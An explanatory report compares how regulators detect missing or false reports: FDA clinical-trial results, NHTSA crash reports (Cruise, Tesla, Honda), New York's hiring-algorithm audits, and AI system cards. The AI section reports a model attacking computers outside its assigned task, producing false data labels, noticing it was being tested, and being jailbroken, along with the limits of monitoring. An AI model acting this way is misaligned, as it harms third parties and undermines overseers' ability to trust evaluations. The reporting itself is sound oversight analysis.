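Funders should have more influence, since a researcher who loses a grant may be unable to run the next trial. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, can withhold money from grantees who owe results. It can also keep what UAEM calls a "Problems List" of delinquent researchers and share it with the FDA. The NIH's powers matter most when a researcher's only duty to report comes from the terms of a grant, because the FDA cannot enforce those terms.

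In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department examined 72 NIH-funded trials and found that sponsors had reported results late or not at all for just over half of them. NIH had taken few steps against those responsible and had kept giving them money for new research. So we can't tell from this record how well the threat of losing a grant would work if NIH carried it out.

The FDA's own letters have the best evidence of raising compliance. RAPS reported that a team led by Ramachandran examined 57 pre-notices about missing information and found that sponsors took a median of 22 days to supply it. Some sponsors had been long overdue, so the letters probably prompted many of the filings. Letters would help most if Wicks and Clissold are right about the causes of noncompliance, because a letter reminds a sponsor that has forgotten and makes it assign someone to do the work.

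### Are letters enough?

In 2023 UAEM petitioned the FDA to send at least 250 pre-notices a year, to issue formal notices more readily and to fine sponsors that still refused. It also asked the agency to publish its pre-notices. The FDA (2024) granted that last request, having already published them in December 2023, but rejected the others.

The FDA mainly argued that letters usually obtain the missing results and that fines take a lot of work to impose. To impose a fine, the agency must assemble evidence and witnesses and prove its case to an administrative law judge. The sponsor can appeal to a board in the health department, and then to a federal court. Staff who work on these cases are not available for other work, such as following up on inspections that may have found risks to patients. The FDA also argued that missing registry entries for approved products do less harm than they seem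 to, because it has already reviewed much fuller data and published its findings. It therefore gives more attention to trials of unapproved products that address a serious public need.

The agency offered two pieces of evidence that its approach worked. All five formal notices it had issued by December 2023 had been resolved. It had also carried out more than 430 inspections of sponsors and investigators since 2017 and found few breaches of the reporting rules.

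The first supports the claim that letters work on the people who receive them, as does the 22-day median. Neither gives the share of recipients who complied, and the FDA did not provide one. It would be wrong to infer from the totals (232 pre-notices and eight formal notices) that 97% of recipients complied, because the FDA closes some cases without obtaining any results, for instance when the company no longer exists, and other cases were still open. If Ramachandran's team calculated the median only from sponsors that eventually filed, it also leaves out those that never did.

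The FDA's inspections suggested that breaches were rare, but in April 2026, a little over two years after its reply, the agency announced that almost 30% of trials had no results. The most likely explanation is that the sponsors it inspects are not typical. Fewer than 5% of its pre-notices came from inspections and complaints, so inspections were evidently a poor way to find missing results.

The small number of letters is a bigger problem for the FDA's case. On 30 March 2026 the FDA sent reminders about more than 3,000 trials that seemed to lack results or had not passed the quality review. Even if all 232 pre-notices had succeeded, they would have dealt with only a few hundred trials in more than twelve years. At its 2024 pace, the FDA would need decades to send pre-notices about the rest.

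In 2024 the FDA explained that it could not go faster because no software could reliably tell which trials the law covered, so staff had to check confidential documents by hand. Such care makes sense before a formal accusation, but a reminder doesn't require the same certainty. In March 2026 the agency contacted more than 2,200 companies and researchers at once because they appeared to owe results. It could probably have done something similar years earlier.

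A letter gets one late report filed, while a fine can make other sponsors file on time because they see the penalty for lateness. Under the current system, a sponsor that wants to delay an embarrassing result can wait for a pre-notice, file within a month and pay nothing. DeVito and colleagues argue that compliance will improve only when regulators routinely impose fines. They may be right, but the American record can't confirm it because the FDA has never routinely fined sponsors.

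The FDA could reserve fines for solvent sponsors that have ignored a formal notice, which is roughly what its own guidance proposes. It sent eight formal notices in five years, so it would have had only a handful of cases to bring. Fining everyone on the FDA's list would be harder to justify. A defunct company can't pay, and a daily fine could ruin some of the many small biotechnology companies and individual doctors on the list without producing any trial results.

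The March 2026 reminders could test the FDA's position much better than the 57 letters did, if the agency publishes how many of those 3,000 trials have since reported and how long they took to do so.

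## Crash reports from carmakers and automated vehicles

The FDA can tell from its registry that a trial's results are overdue, but only the sponsor knows the results. By contrast, people outside the company usually witness a road crash or deal with its consequences, including police, ambulance crews, insurers and lawyers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that investigates vehicle defects and oversees recalls, therefore has a better chance than most regulators of noticing a missing or incomplete report. It runs one reporting system for claims against vehicle manufacturers in general and another for crashes of vehicles that partly or wholly drive themselves.

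### Early-warning reports and Honda's missing claims

Congress passed the TREAD Act in 2000, after Firestone tyres failed on Ford vehicles and caused many fatal crashes. Under the act, manufacturers send NHTSA early-warning reports every quarter. Larger carmakers list each claim that a defect in one of their vehicles killed or injured someone, and give totals for other data such as warranty claims and customer complaints. A cluster of similar claims can reveal a defect before it hurts many more people.

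NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that a carmaker doesn't have to report even a fatal crash unless someone outside the company alleges a defect. Small manufacturers don't have to report injuries. The reports don't identify which vehicles have automated driving or driver assistance, and they arrive too late for NHTSA to send investigators while the evidence is fresh.

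Honda omitted 1,729 claims of death or injury from these reports between 2003 and 2014. It blamed data-entry mistakes, faulty computer code and an overly narrow reading of what counted as written notice of a claim. In January 2015 NHTSA fined the company $35 million for those omissions and another $35 million for leaving out certain warranty and goodwill repairs. Each fine was the most the law then allowed for a related series of violations.

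People outside Honda made all 1,729 claims, yet Honda kept omitting claims from its reports for eleven years. Claimants had little reason to check whether Honda had reported their claims to NHTSA, and NHTSA had no list of claims to compare with Honda's reports.

### The Standing General Order

In June 2021 NHTSA issued its Standing General Order, which created a faster reporting system for automated vehicles. It has amended the order three times since. The order binds only the companies that NHTSA names and serves with it (106 in 2026), so the agency has a full list of the companies that might have to file.

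The order covers two kinds of technology. A driver-assistance system at "Level 2" can steer and control speed at the same time, but a human driver must pay attention throughout. An automated driving system (Levels 3 to 5) can do all of the driving, at least in some conditions, as in a driverless taxi. A crash counts if the system was on at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets these deadlines:

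| Result of the crash | Automated driving | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | 5 days | 5 days |
| A tow truck removes a vehicle, with none of the above | 5 days | No report |
| Only property damage, probably above $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Only property damage of $1,000 or less, and the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of the next month | No report |

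The deadline runs from the day the company has "notice" of the crash. NHTSA defines notice as information from any source, including a news story, a lawsuit or data sent by the vehicle, whether or not the company has verified it. A company that learns something materially new about a five-day crash must update certain parts of its report by the middle of the following month. A company that files a late, incomplete or untruthful report risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a cap of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

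The rules were stricter before the latest amendment took effect in June 2025. Companies had one day to report deaths, hospital cases and crashes involving people outside a car, and then had to file an update within ten days. They had to report Level 2 crashes that led to a tow, and all crashes of automated driving systems, however minor. A company with nothing to report in a given month had to confirm that in writing. The amendment ended all of these duties. It also allowed one company to report on behalf of others when several were responsible for the same vehicle, such as its manufacturer and the firm that operated it.

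NHTSA considered further changes in 2026, when it needed approval from OMB, the White House budget office, to keep collecting the reports for another three years. It received 14 comments, most of which supported the extension, and decided not to change the order. The agency had earlier announced that it would propose a rule to make the order permanent, according to Mondaq, but in May 2026 it was still seeking to extend the temporary one.

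### What Cruise left out

On the night of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a company majority-owned by General Motors. The taxi braked too late to avoid her, and she fell underneath. It stopped, then moved again and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

The next day Cruise gave NHTSA a video of the crash and its aftermath. Later that day it filed its one-day report, which NHTSA says did not describe the dragging. According to Products Liability Law Reporter, the ten-day update also omitted the dragging, and Cruise first disclosed it in an updated report in November.

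NHTSA therefore had the evidence before it received the incomplete report. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which grants permits for driverless cars, had less information. CleanTechnica's *Cruise And Its Parent Company, General Motors, Must Pay $1.5 Million Penalty* reports that state regulators first saw a video that ended when the taxi stopped for the first time. The DMV said it learned from another government agency that the taxi had moved again, and that it obtained the full footage on 13 October. Cruise insisted at the time that it had shown the DMV the whole video.

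Four authorities then acted against the company.

| Date | Authority | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | California DMV | Suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars |
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 fine |
| 30 September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million civil penalty under a consent order |
| November 2024 | US Department of Justice | $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement |

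A consent order is a settlement that the company agrees to follow. This one covered several incomplete reports, including the two about the October crash. Cruise had to submit a plan for improving its reporting and, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Penalized Over Incomplete Reports on Robotaxi Crash*, meet NHTSA officials every quarter. According to SFist (2024), for two years Cruise also had to report traffic violations and all software updates.

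Cruise told NHTSA that it had reviewed the crash reasonably and in good faith. But six weeks after the consent order, it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation. The prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if Cruise kept to their agreement.

The fines total about $2.1 million, which was little for a company of Cruise's size. But NHTSA's share was not especially lenient given the maximum the law allows. The two October reports stayed incomplete for roughly five or six weeks, and at today's maximum daily rate, two violations of that length would bring a fine of around $2 million. A daily fine stays fairly small if the company corrects its report within weeks, even when the report concealed something serious.

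Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more. The company halted driverless operations nationwide and, as Fortune (2024) reports, recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024. We can't attribute all of this to the omission, because the DMV also considered the cars unsafe and might have taken away the permits even if Cruise had reported the dragging promptly. But the DMV gave misrepresentation as one of its grounds, so an operator that depends on a state permit now has a good reason to be candid.

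### Tesla's late reports

In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into late crash reports from Tesla, whose cars have Level 2 driver assistance. Tesla had submitted many reports several months or more after the crash, although most were due within one or five days of the company learning of it. It filed many of the late reports in a single batch and others over time. According to NHTSA (2025), Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had since fixed.

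A report filed months after a crash can still be on time if the carmaker had only just learned of the crash. In September 2025, NHTSA sent Tesla a letter, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), listing 123 reports with suspicious gaps between crash and report. The agency asked when Tesla first had notice of each crash. It also asked about failures in the software that searches the company's data and about faulty communication modules in the cars.

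Those details could decide whether Tesla broke the rules. If a car's module never transmitted the crash data, Tesla may not have had notice. If the data reached Tesla's servers but its software failed to find it, Tesla arguably did have notice, because NHTSA counts information a company has received in any form. If a company could avoid the deadline by not looking at its own data, it would have little reason to maintain the software that searches it.

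Some crashes may never have been reported. NHTSA had heard of customers who claimed to have crashed while using Tesla's driver assistance, and in its September letter it asked for a list of every such crash that Tesla had not reported. In a second letter, dated 10 October, NHTSA dropped that request and instead asked how Tesla handles claims that its own data don't support. NHTSA also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people, which the agency had learned about from a newspaper article. Tesla may have a good reason, for instance that its driver assistance was off.

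If all 123 reports were six weeks late and counted as one related series of violations, fines at the maximum daily rate would reach the $139 million cap. But the inquiry was still open in late April 2026, eight months after it began, according to Money Talks News' *Tesla Model Y Probe Ends. What It Means for Buyers, Stock Prices* (2026).

### Evidence from outside the company

A serious crash leaves evidence that the company doesn't control. Police write a report, a hospital treats the injured, and an insurer opens a file. Passers-by may film the scene, and relatives may sue or talk to journalists. *Comments of the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators* notes that state officials also deal with automated vehicles in crash investigations, roadside enforcement and emergency response. To hide the crash completely, a company would need all of these people to stay silent. By contrast,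 when a model misbehaves on an AI developer's internal systems, there may be no outside witnesses.

This evidence makes missing reports much easier to find. NHTSA learned of the four deaths in the Tesla case from a single news article, without access to the company's records. It could then search its files for a matching report and ask Tesla why there wasn't one.

Outside evidence is less useful for establishing the details of a crash. In San Francisco, bystanders could see that a woman was under the taxi, but the clearest record of the taxi's second movement came from Cruise's own cameras. NHTSA could check the narrative against the full video because Cruise had handed it over. If Cruise had provided a video that ended at the first stop, officials would have had to rely on witnesses or a later investigation.

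Missing reports are probably harder to detect for Level 2 driver-assistance systems than for driverless taxis. People at the scene of a taxi crash can see that the car had no driver. When a privately owned car crashes, a police officer sees a person in the driver's seat and often can't tell whether driver assistance was on 20 seconds before the crash. The evidence that the crash must be reported may exist only in the car's memory or on the manufacturer's servers. Minor crashes are hard to detect for either technology, because people may not call the police.

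Comparing companies' reports with other records also takes staff time. NHTSA expects about 9,600 reports and updates a year. It estimates that an analyst will spend 15 minutes on each of three-quarters of them and about two hours on each of the rest, which adds up to the work of three or four full-time staff. So the agency can read everything it gets. But 15 minutes is only long enough to decide whether a crash deserves a closer look, and hardly long enough to obtain a police report and check the company's account against it.

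### What the public figures can't show

NHTSA publishes much of the data and warns about their limits on its crash data page. One limit is that companies learn of crashes in very different ways. Some manufacturers automatically receive data from their cars after a crash, while others have to wait for a complaint or a lawsuit. A manufacturer with better data will report more crashes and can look more dangerous than a competitor with less data.

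Companies can also ask NHTSA to withhold three pieces of information from the public: the version of the automation system, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. They must mark the specific words they consider confidential and justify the request. NHTSA can still check the full text, but outsiders can't check the redacted parts. Cruise should have described the dragging in the narrative. If that field had been redacted, a journalist who had seen the video could not have spotted the omission.

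The order doesn't require companies to report how many miles their vehicles drove, so crash rates can't be calculated from the reports alone. The most common mistake is to compare companies by their number of crashes. If one company has 100 crashes in 50 million miles and another has 10 crashes in one million miles, the second company's crash rate is five times as high, even though it reports a tenth as many crashes.

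Comparing the two technologies is just as misleading. NHTSA expects reports on about 5,400 crashes a year from automated driving systems and about 3,700 from Level 2 systems, although far more cars on the road have Level 2 systems. Automated driving companies must report minor collisions that Level 2 manufacturers don't have to report, and they usually monitor their fleets closely. The 2025 amendment also removed some types of crash from the count, so a fall in the total after June 2025 would not mean that the vehicles had become safer.

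### The case for asking less

Companies had good arguments against the old one-day deadline. It required them to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, and some commenters told NHTSA that rushing made errors more likely. The agency often didn't follow up for several days anyway, and most companies contacted it directly after a notable crash. NHTSA also found that duplicate reports on the same crash added little and sometimes caused confusion.

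NHTSA estimates that the changes will cut the time companies spend on the reports from 31,300 hours a year to about 19,200. That labour will cost around $2.4 million a year, or $22,000 for the average company. Commenters in the 2026 consultation included the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, and the consumer group Consumer Reports (2026), which wanted reporting to stay mandatory. Some commenters asked NHTSA to change what counts as a "crash" or as "notice". A narrower definition of notice would save companies work on unverified claims, but it could also excuse them from reporting crashes that their own data failed to record.

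Cruise left the dragging out of both its one-day report and its ten-day update. It already had the full video when it filed the first, so haste doesn't explain the omission. Under the current order, its first report would have been due around 7 October, with no update due until 15 November. A longer deadline helps a company that is still establishing the facts, but it also gives a company that wants to hide them more time before anyone can compare its account with other evidence.

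Some of the abolished paperwork also had a use that NHTSA's estimates don't count. When two companies report the same crash separately, their reports can contradict each other, which might reveal that one of them left something out. NHTSA also gave up the monthly statements that there was nothing to report, which served the same purpose as the confirmation GAO wanted from agencies that conclude international agreements. The categories of paperwork that NHTSA abolished outright, which probably include these statements, had taken about 5,600 hours a year, or roughly an hour a week for each company.

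## New York City's audits of hiring algorithms

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires employers to publish a yearly independent audit of software that screens job applicants. Each employer judges whether the law covers its own software, and applicants rarely learn how much a program's score counted. By contrast, NHTSA names the companies that must report crashes, and a serious crash usually has witnesses. New York was the first place in the world to require such audits of commercial algorithms, so its record is a useful guide to the independent audits that some lawmakers now want for frontier AI developers.

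### What an employer owes

The city enacted the law in December 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. The law applies to any "automated employment decision tool". The term means software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to produce a simple output about a person, such as a score or a recommendation, and that substantially assists or replaces human judgement. A spreadsheet or a junk-mail filter doesn't count. As Mondaq's *Navigating New York City's Law On Use Of AI In Hiring* explains, the law covers screening for a job or a promotion, but not decisions on pay or dismissal, or searches for people who haven't applied.

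An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor can't have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and can't have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website. It must also notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP)'s *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. Nobody has to send the audit to the city, so DCWP has no submitted reports to check against a list.

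The audit compares how the tool treats people of different sexes and races. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates the share of each group that advances and divides it by the share for the most successful group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance. The women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it might be breaking others.

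An employer that doesn't comply faces a fine of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. One violation lasting a year could cost up to $547,500. The statute doesn't specify whether to count violations by tool, by job posting or by applicant, so the maximum fine is hard to predict.

### Checking 391 employers

In the autumn of 2023, a few months after enforcement began, 155 Cornell University students searched for the audits on the websites, LinkedIn profiles and Indeed profiles of 391 employers. They spent up to half an hour on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) then verified the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask whether the students had missed anything.

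| Employers | Checked | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. The figures are rough because the students didn't apply for jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants. The sample also consisted largely of companies that hire Cornell graduates. The researchers had deliberately made some employers with known audits eligible for the sample, which would make audits look more common than they were.

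Wright and colleagues explain why nobody can conclude that 95% of these employers broke the law. DCWP's rule covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule conclusions reached by other means, including human decisions. If two employers rent the same résumé-scoring program, and one interviews whoever scores highest while the other gives the score the same weight as a recruiter's rating, only the first needs an audit. An outsider can't tell from their websites which employer that is.

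An employer with no audit online may use no such software, or may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that its software is not covered. It may also be waiting for an auditor or hiding an audit. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". The public can count the employers that have complied but not those that haven't. With clinical trials, by contrast, anyone can use the registry to work out which results are overdue.

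Of the 26 employers that completed the researchers' survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Some were surely right, but the researchers couldn't check any of the answers.

### The audits that employers did post

Of 386 impact ratios in the published audits that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. But in interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many of the tools on the market, possibly most, fail that rule. Several auditors also had clients who had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. The interviews can't show how often this happens, but they make selective publication a more likely explanation for the good results than unusually fair software.

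One employer had removed its audit from its website before the study began. An archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas. The employer didn't reply to the researchers, and it may have removed the audit because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

Gerchick and colleagues later spent hundreds of hours trying to collect every audit published by early November 2024, and found 116 in 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies use software to manage job applications. The gap suggests that some companies may be violating the law, but it doesn't show how many, because much of that software may fall outside the law.

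The audits were also hard to preserve, because employers and auditors often posted a new one at the same web address, which erased the earlier results. Without an archive, nobody could see whether a tool had become less fair, or whether an employer had let a year pass between audits. The city keeps no public collection of the audits, so researchers had to make their own copies.

Missing data can change the result of even a published audit, because many applicants don't state their sex or race. In an invented example, 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, so the women's selection rate is 0.9 times the men's. Another 50 applicants don't state their sex, and 10 of them advance. If all 50 are women, the women's true selection rate is 55 out of 150, which is about 0.73 times the men's and below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could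 often hide a breach of the rule in this way.

### Unclear definitions and legal advice

Employers can fairly complain that the city took a long time to settle what the law meant. CIO Dive reported that DCWP proposed a rule, revised it after a public hearing and revised it again after a second. DCWP also postponed enforcement twice. Whether the final rule applies still depends on how much weight a recruiter gives a score. A company may never have written that down, and it may differ between recruiters.

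In ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law*, an adviser named White reports that several clients dropped their audits after the final rule appeared in April 2023, because they believed their staff were involved enough in decisions to put their tools outside the law. These clients were following the rule if their staff gave other factors at least as much weight as the tools' output. But some employers seem to have misread it. Wright and colleagues found companies assuring applicants that they didn't rely *solely* on automated tools, which isn't enough to exempt them from the law.

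An employer that accepts that its tool is covered, pays for an audit, and then hides the result while still using the tool can't blame unclear definitions. Its likelier motive is fear of lawsuits. A ratio below 0.8 is useful evidence for a rejected applicant or for the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, and publishing it doesn't protect the employer from either. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may therefore advise clients that breaking the city's law is safer. This is their conjecture, but it fits what the auditors told their colleagues.

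They also argue that a discrimination case can cost far more than the city's fine. The case they cite is a weak example, since the company settled with federal authorities for $365,000, less than the maximum city fine for one violation lasting a year. The argument is stronger if it compares how likely each outcome is. An employer that posts a bad ratio gives its opponents evidence, while one that posts nothing risks a fine only if DCWP investigates.

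### How the city looked for violations

DCWP had brought no enforcement actions by September 2024, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). The New York State Comptroller audited DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called the enforcement "ineffective".

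DCWP mostly waited for complaints and received few. The auditors tested the system by calling 311, the city's general helpline, and posing as people with a complaint. According to DLA Piper, 75% of the calls went to the wrong place. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of the violation. The city did not record most of the test calls as complaints about hiring tools. According to a vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, the auditors made 12 test calls, and the city received two real complaints in two years. If that count of test calls is right, nine were misrouted, and the sample is too small to establish the true rate.

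DCWP once reviewed employers without waiting for complaints. It examined 32 companies and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. The potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and whether the results were properly public. No court or agency has ruled on them, and one company could account for several, but the difference is still large. DCWP had made little use of experts in the city's technology office who could have helped it interpret the audits.

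The choice of companies was a bigger weakness. DCWP took the 32 from lists, compiled at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, of companies that had published audits. It therefore could not have found an employer that had not published an audit.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread noncompliance and that it lacked the resources to do much beyond answering complaints. The first claim is weak evidence of compliance, because the agency had hardly looked for violations. DCWP accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Its promises included clearer instructions for complainants, proper tracking of complaints, closer reviews with outside technical help, and monitoring of whether employers renew their audits each year. It declined to study why so few people complained, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate all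 17 of the auditors' findings.

Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller's auditors concluded that it did have this power. They were probably right, since DCWP had already reviewed 32 companies unprompted and defended its approach by citing its resources.

### Why so few people complain

Employers are supposed to notify candidates that software will assess them. But an employer that decides its tool isn't covered by the law sends no notice, so the candidates with the most reason to complain are the least likely to know that software assessed them. Even a rejected applicant who suspects it can't see how much weight the recruiter gave the software's score, and the employer's legal duty depends on that weight.

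The Comptroller's figures allow a crude estimate of the expected penalty when a candidate phoned to complain about a genuine violation. If a quarter of such calls reached DCWP, and DCWP recognised one violation in 17, a call had about a one in 70 chance of leading to a finding. If DCWP also imposed the maximum fine for a year-long violation every time it found one, the expected penalty was around $8,000. This estimate ignores online complaints and rests on very small numbers. It also assumes that somebody complained, which almost nobody did, so the real expected penalty was much lower.

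Columbia News Service reported that a few employers had stopped using the tools altogether, and one company in the Cornell survey had stopped using them for jobs in New York. Cautious employers may obey a law that nobody enforces, or avoid the activity it regulates. Whether applicants benefited is unknown, because no one has to publish the same ratios for human recruiters.

### A more aggressive agency in 2026

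DCWP's new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) describes DCWP's plans to add 71 positions to its staff of 450 and create a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists who will help build cases. In the autumn DCWP issued a policy statement warning companies about algorithms that could harm consumers or workers. In October it proposed a rule that would prevent companies from escaping liability under consumer-protection law by blaming their technology.

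These changes address DCWP's complaint about resources, and the new staff should be able to read a bias audit. There is less evidence that hiring tools are a priority. The largest penalty WilmerHale describes is a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash over workers' pay. In June and August 2026, National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) and a Washington Legal Foundation briefing (2026) still presented the Comptroller's audit as the main development on Local Law 144.

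Under the DoorDash settlement, workers will be able to send details of their trips directly to DCWP, which can compare them with what the company paid. Job applicants covered by the hiring law have no equivalent evidence to send, because the employer and its vendor hold the scores.

More staff also won't settle which employers must get an audit. Wright and colleagues propose covering any tool that reduces an applicant's data to a score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it, and collecting all audits in one public repository. This would burden some employers that barely look at the scores. A milder option would let employers keep judging whether they are covered, but require those that use scoring software to file a short statement naming the tool and explaining why they think it is exempt. DCWP could then choose which explanations to check, and would have a written record of any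 false ones.

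## The safety reports AI companies publish with their models

Leading AI companies began publishing safety reports on their models before any law required it, whereas few New York employers posted audits of their hiring software even after the city required them. The AI companies' reports, called system cards or model cards, describe what a model can do, how it might cause harm and what the company has done to prevent that. California and the European Union have since made parts of this practice compulsory, and companies will probably produce their reports to regulators in much the same way as their system cards.

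### How OpenAI produced a system card

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September 2026. The company had tested the model for the three dangers covered by its frontier AI framework, the Preparedness Framework: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development. The framework requires stronger safeguards for models that reach its "High" or "Critical" levels of capability.

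In biology, a model reaches High if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. OpenAI tested for this with four sets of questions about laboratory work and compared Astra's scores with thresholds based on human experts' scores. On 322 virology questions, for example, Astra scored 56%. The threshold was 31%, roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile scored. Astra passed the threshold on three of the four sets, and OpenAI classed it as High.

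OpenAI tested Astra's ability to carry out cyberattacks with standard sets of problems and a harder experiment, in which Astra had to find and exploit unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system. Staff supervised the model but gave it no ideas. After 29 hours, Astra broke through a browser build that turned out to lack some of the usual defences. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

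OpenAI also tested its safeguards against misuse, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests and running other programs that block dangerous answers. Four private firms tried to defeat these safeguards with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its rules. The firms found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a significant jailbreak. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with attacks. The company added protections against these jailbreaks but did not publish how many it had found.

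Other outside groups tested the model itself: the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body; Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models; Irregular, a security company; and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks.

| Tester | Subject | Main result | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Attacks on computers outside the assigned task | Attacks in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out | Simulated internet, and too little time to finish some other tests |
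| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | False data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs | Three days of testing |
| Irregular | Cyberattacks | Solved 86 of 226 challenges, but none of the seven hardest | No successful attacks on fully hardened targets |
| SecureBio | Biological knowledge and tasks | Highest scores it had seen on two virology tests | Work on a computer, not in a laboratory |

AISI's result qualifies one of OpenAI's main claims, that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. (A well-aligned model reliably does what its developers and users intend.) Astra attacked outside targets in 12% of the simulated runs in which nobody had told it whether it could use the internet. But it often suspected that the internet was simulated, and AISI doesn't yet know how much this affected Astra's behaviour.

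After the tests, OpenAI had to judge the results against its own thresholds. Staff wrote an internal Safeguards Report, a Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leaders decided the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. They classed Astra as Critical for cyberattacks and below High for AI that speeds up its own development.

OpenAI thus set the thresholds, ran most of the tests and decided what the results meant. This doesn't always produce a lenient verdict. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and OpenAI could have cited that finding to argue that Astra was below Critical. It relied instead on its own experiments, which had more alarming results.

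But a company can also change its thresholds. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) criticised Anthropic for doing so in *Claude Opus 4.8*. Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons had covered models that could significantly help an attacker. The new threshold is harder to reach because it covers only models that can replace scarce, world-leading experts. Anthropic called this a revision in its policy but a clarification in its system card, so someone who read only the card could have missed that the standard had changed. Outsiders may also dispute whether a company followed its framework, as they did over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex.

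Lawyers and communications staff may also edit what the public sees. METR (2026) disclosed in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post, because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. A company can use this right of approval to protect its secrets, but it could also use it to remove an embarrassing finding.

Companies keep editing their cards after publishing them. By the end of September, OpenAI had logged six changes to the Astra card on three dates. It corrected health scores that came from a faulty test setup, and on 9 September it expanded its account of the alignment tests' limitations. The card's summary now says that Astra's awareness of being tested limits what those tests can show. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a short version of the card published on the day of release, also claims better alignment but does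 not include that caveat.

### What outsiders can check

OpenAI used both models to replay 54,218 tasks from its employees' past work. Its monitoring system flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol, which matches the card's figure of 53% fewer flags. Anyone can check that arithmetic, but the tasks are internal, so nobody outside OpenAI can rerun them or check whether the monitoring system flagged the right ones.

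Some of the cyberattack tests are public, and an outsider could in principle repeat them, but Astra's safeguards would give anyone with an ordinary account a much lower score than OpenAI got. With ordinary access, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a demonstration attack, compared with 92% when OpenAI gave it the settings it offers to vetted security workers. An outsider's lower score therefore wouldn't show that OpenAI's figure was wrong.

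OpenAI also withheld the names and detailed configurations of the browser and operating system that Astra broke into, as well as how the attacks worked. It has reported the flaws to the makers, so outsiders may be able to confirm parts of this account once the makers publish fixes. In the card's section on training, OpenAI describes the data only as "diverse datasets" and doesn't state how much computing power it used.

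### Late and missing cards in 2025

Companies published these reports less reliably in the spring of 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March without a model card and published one about three weeks later. It told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that the card would follow when the model became generally available. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April without a system card and told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

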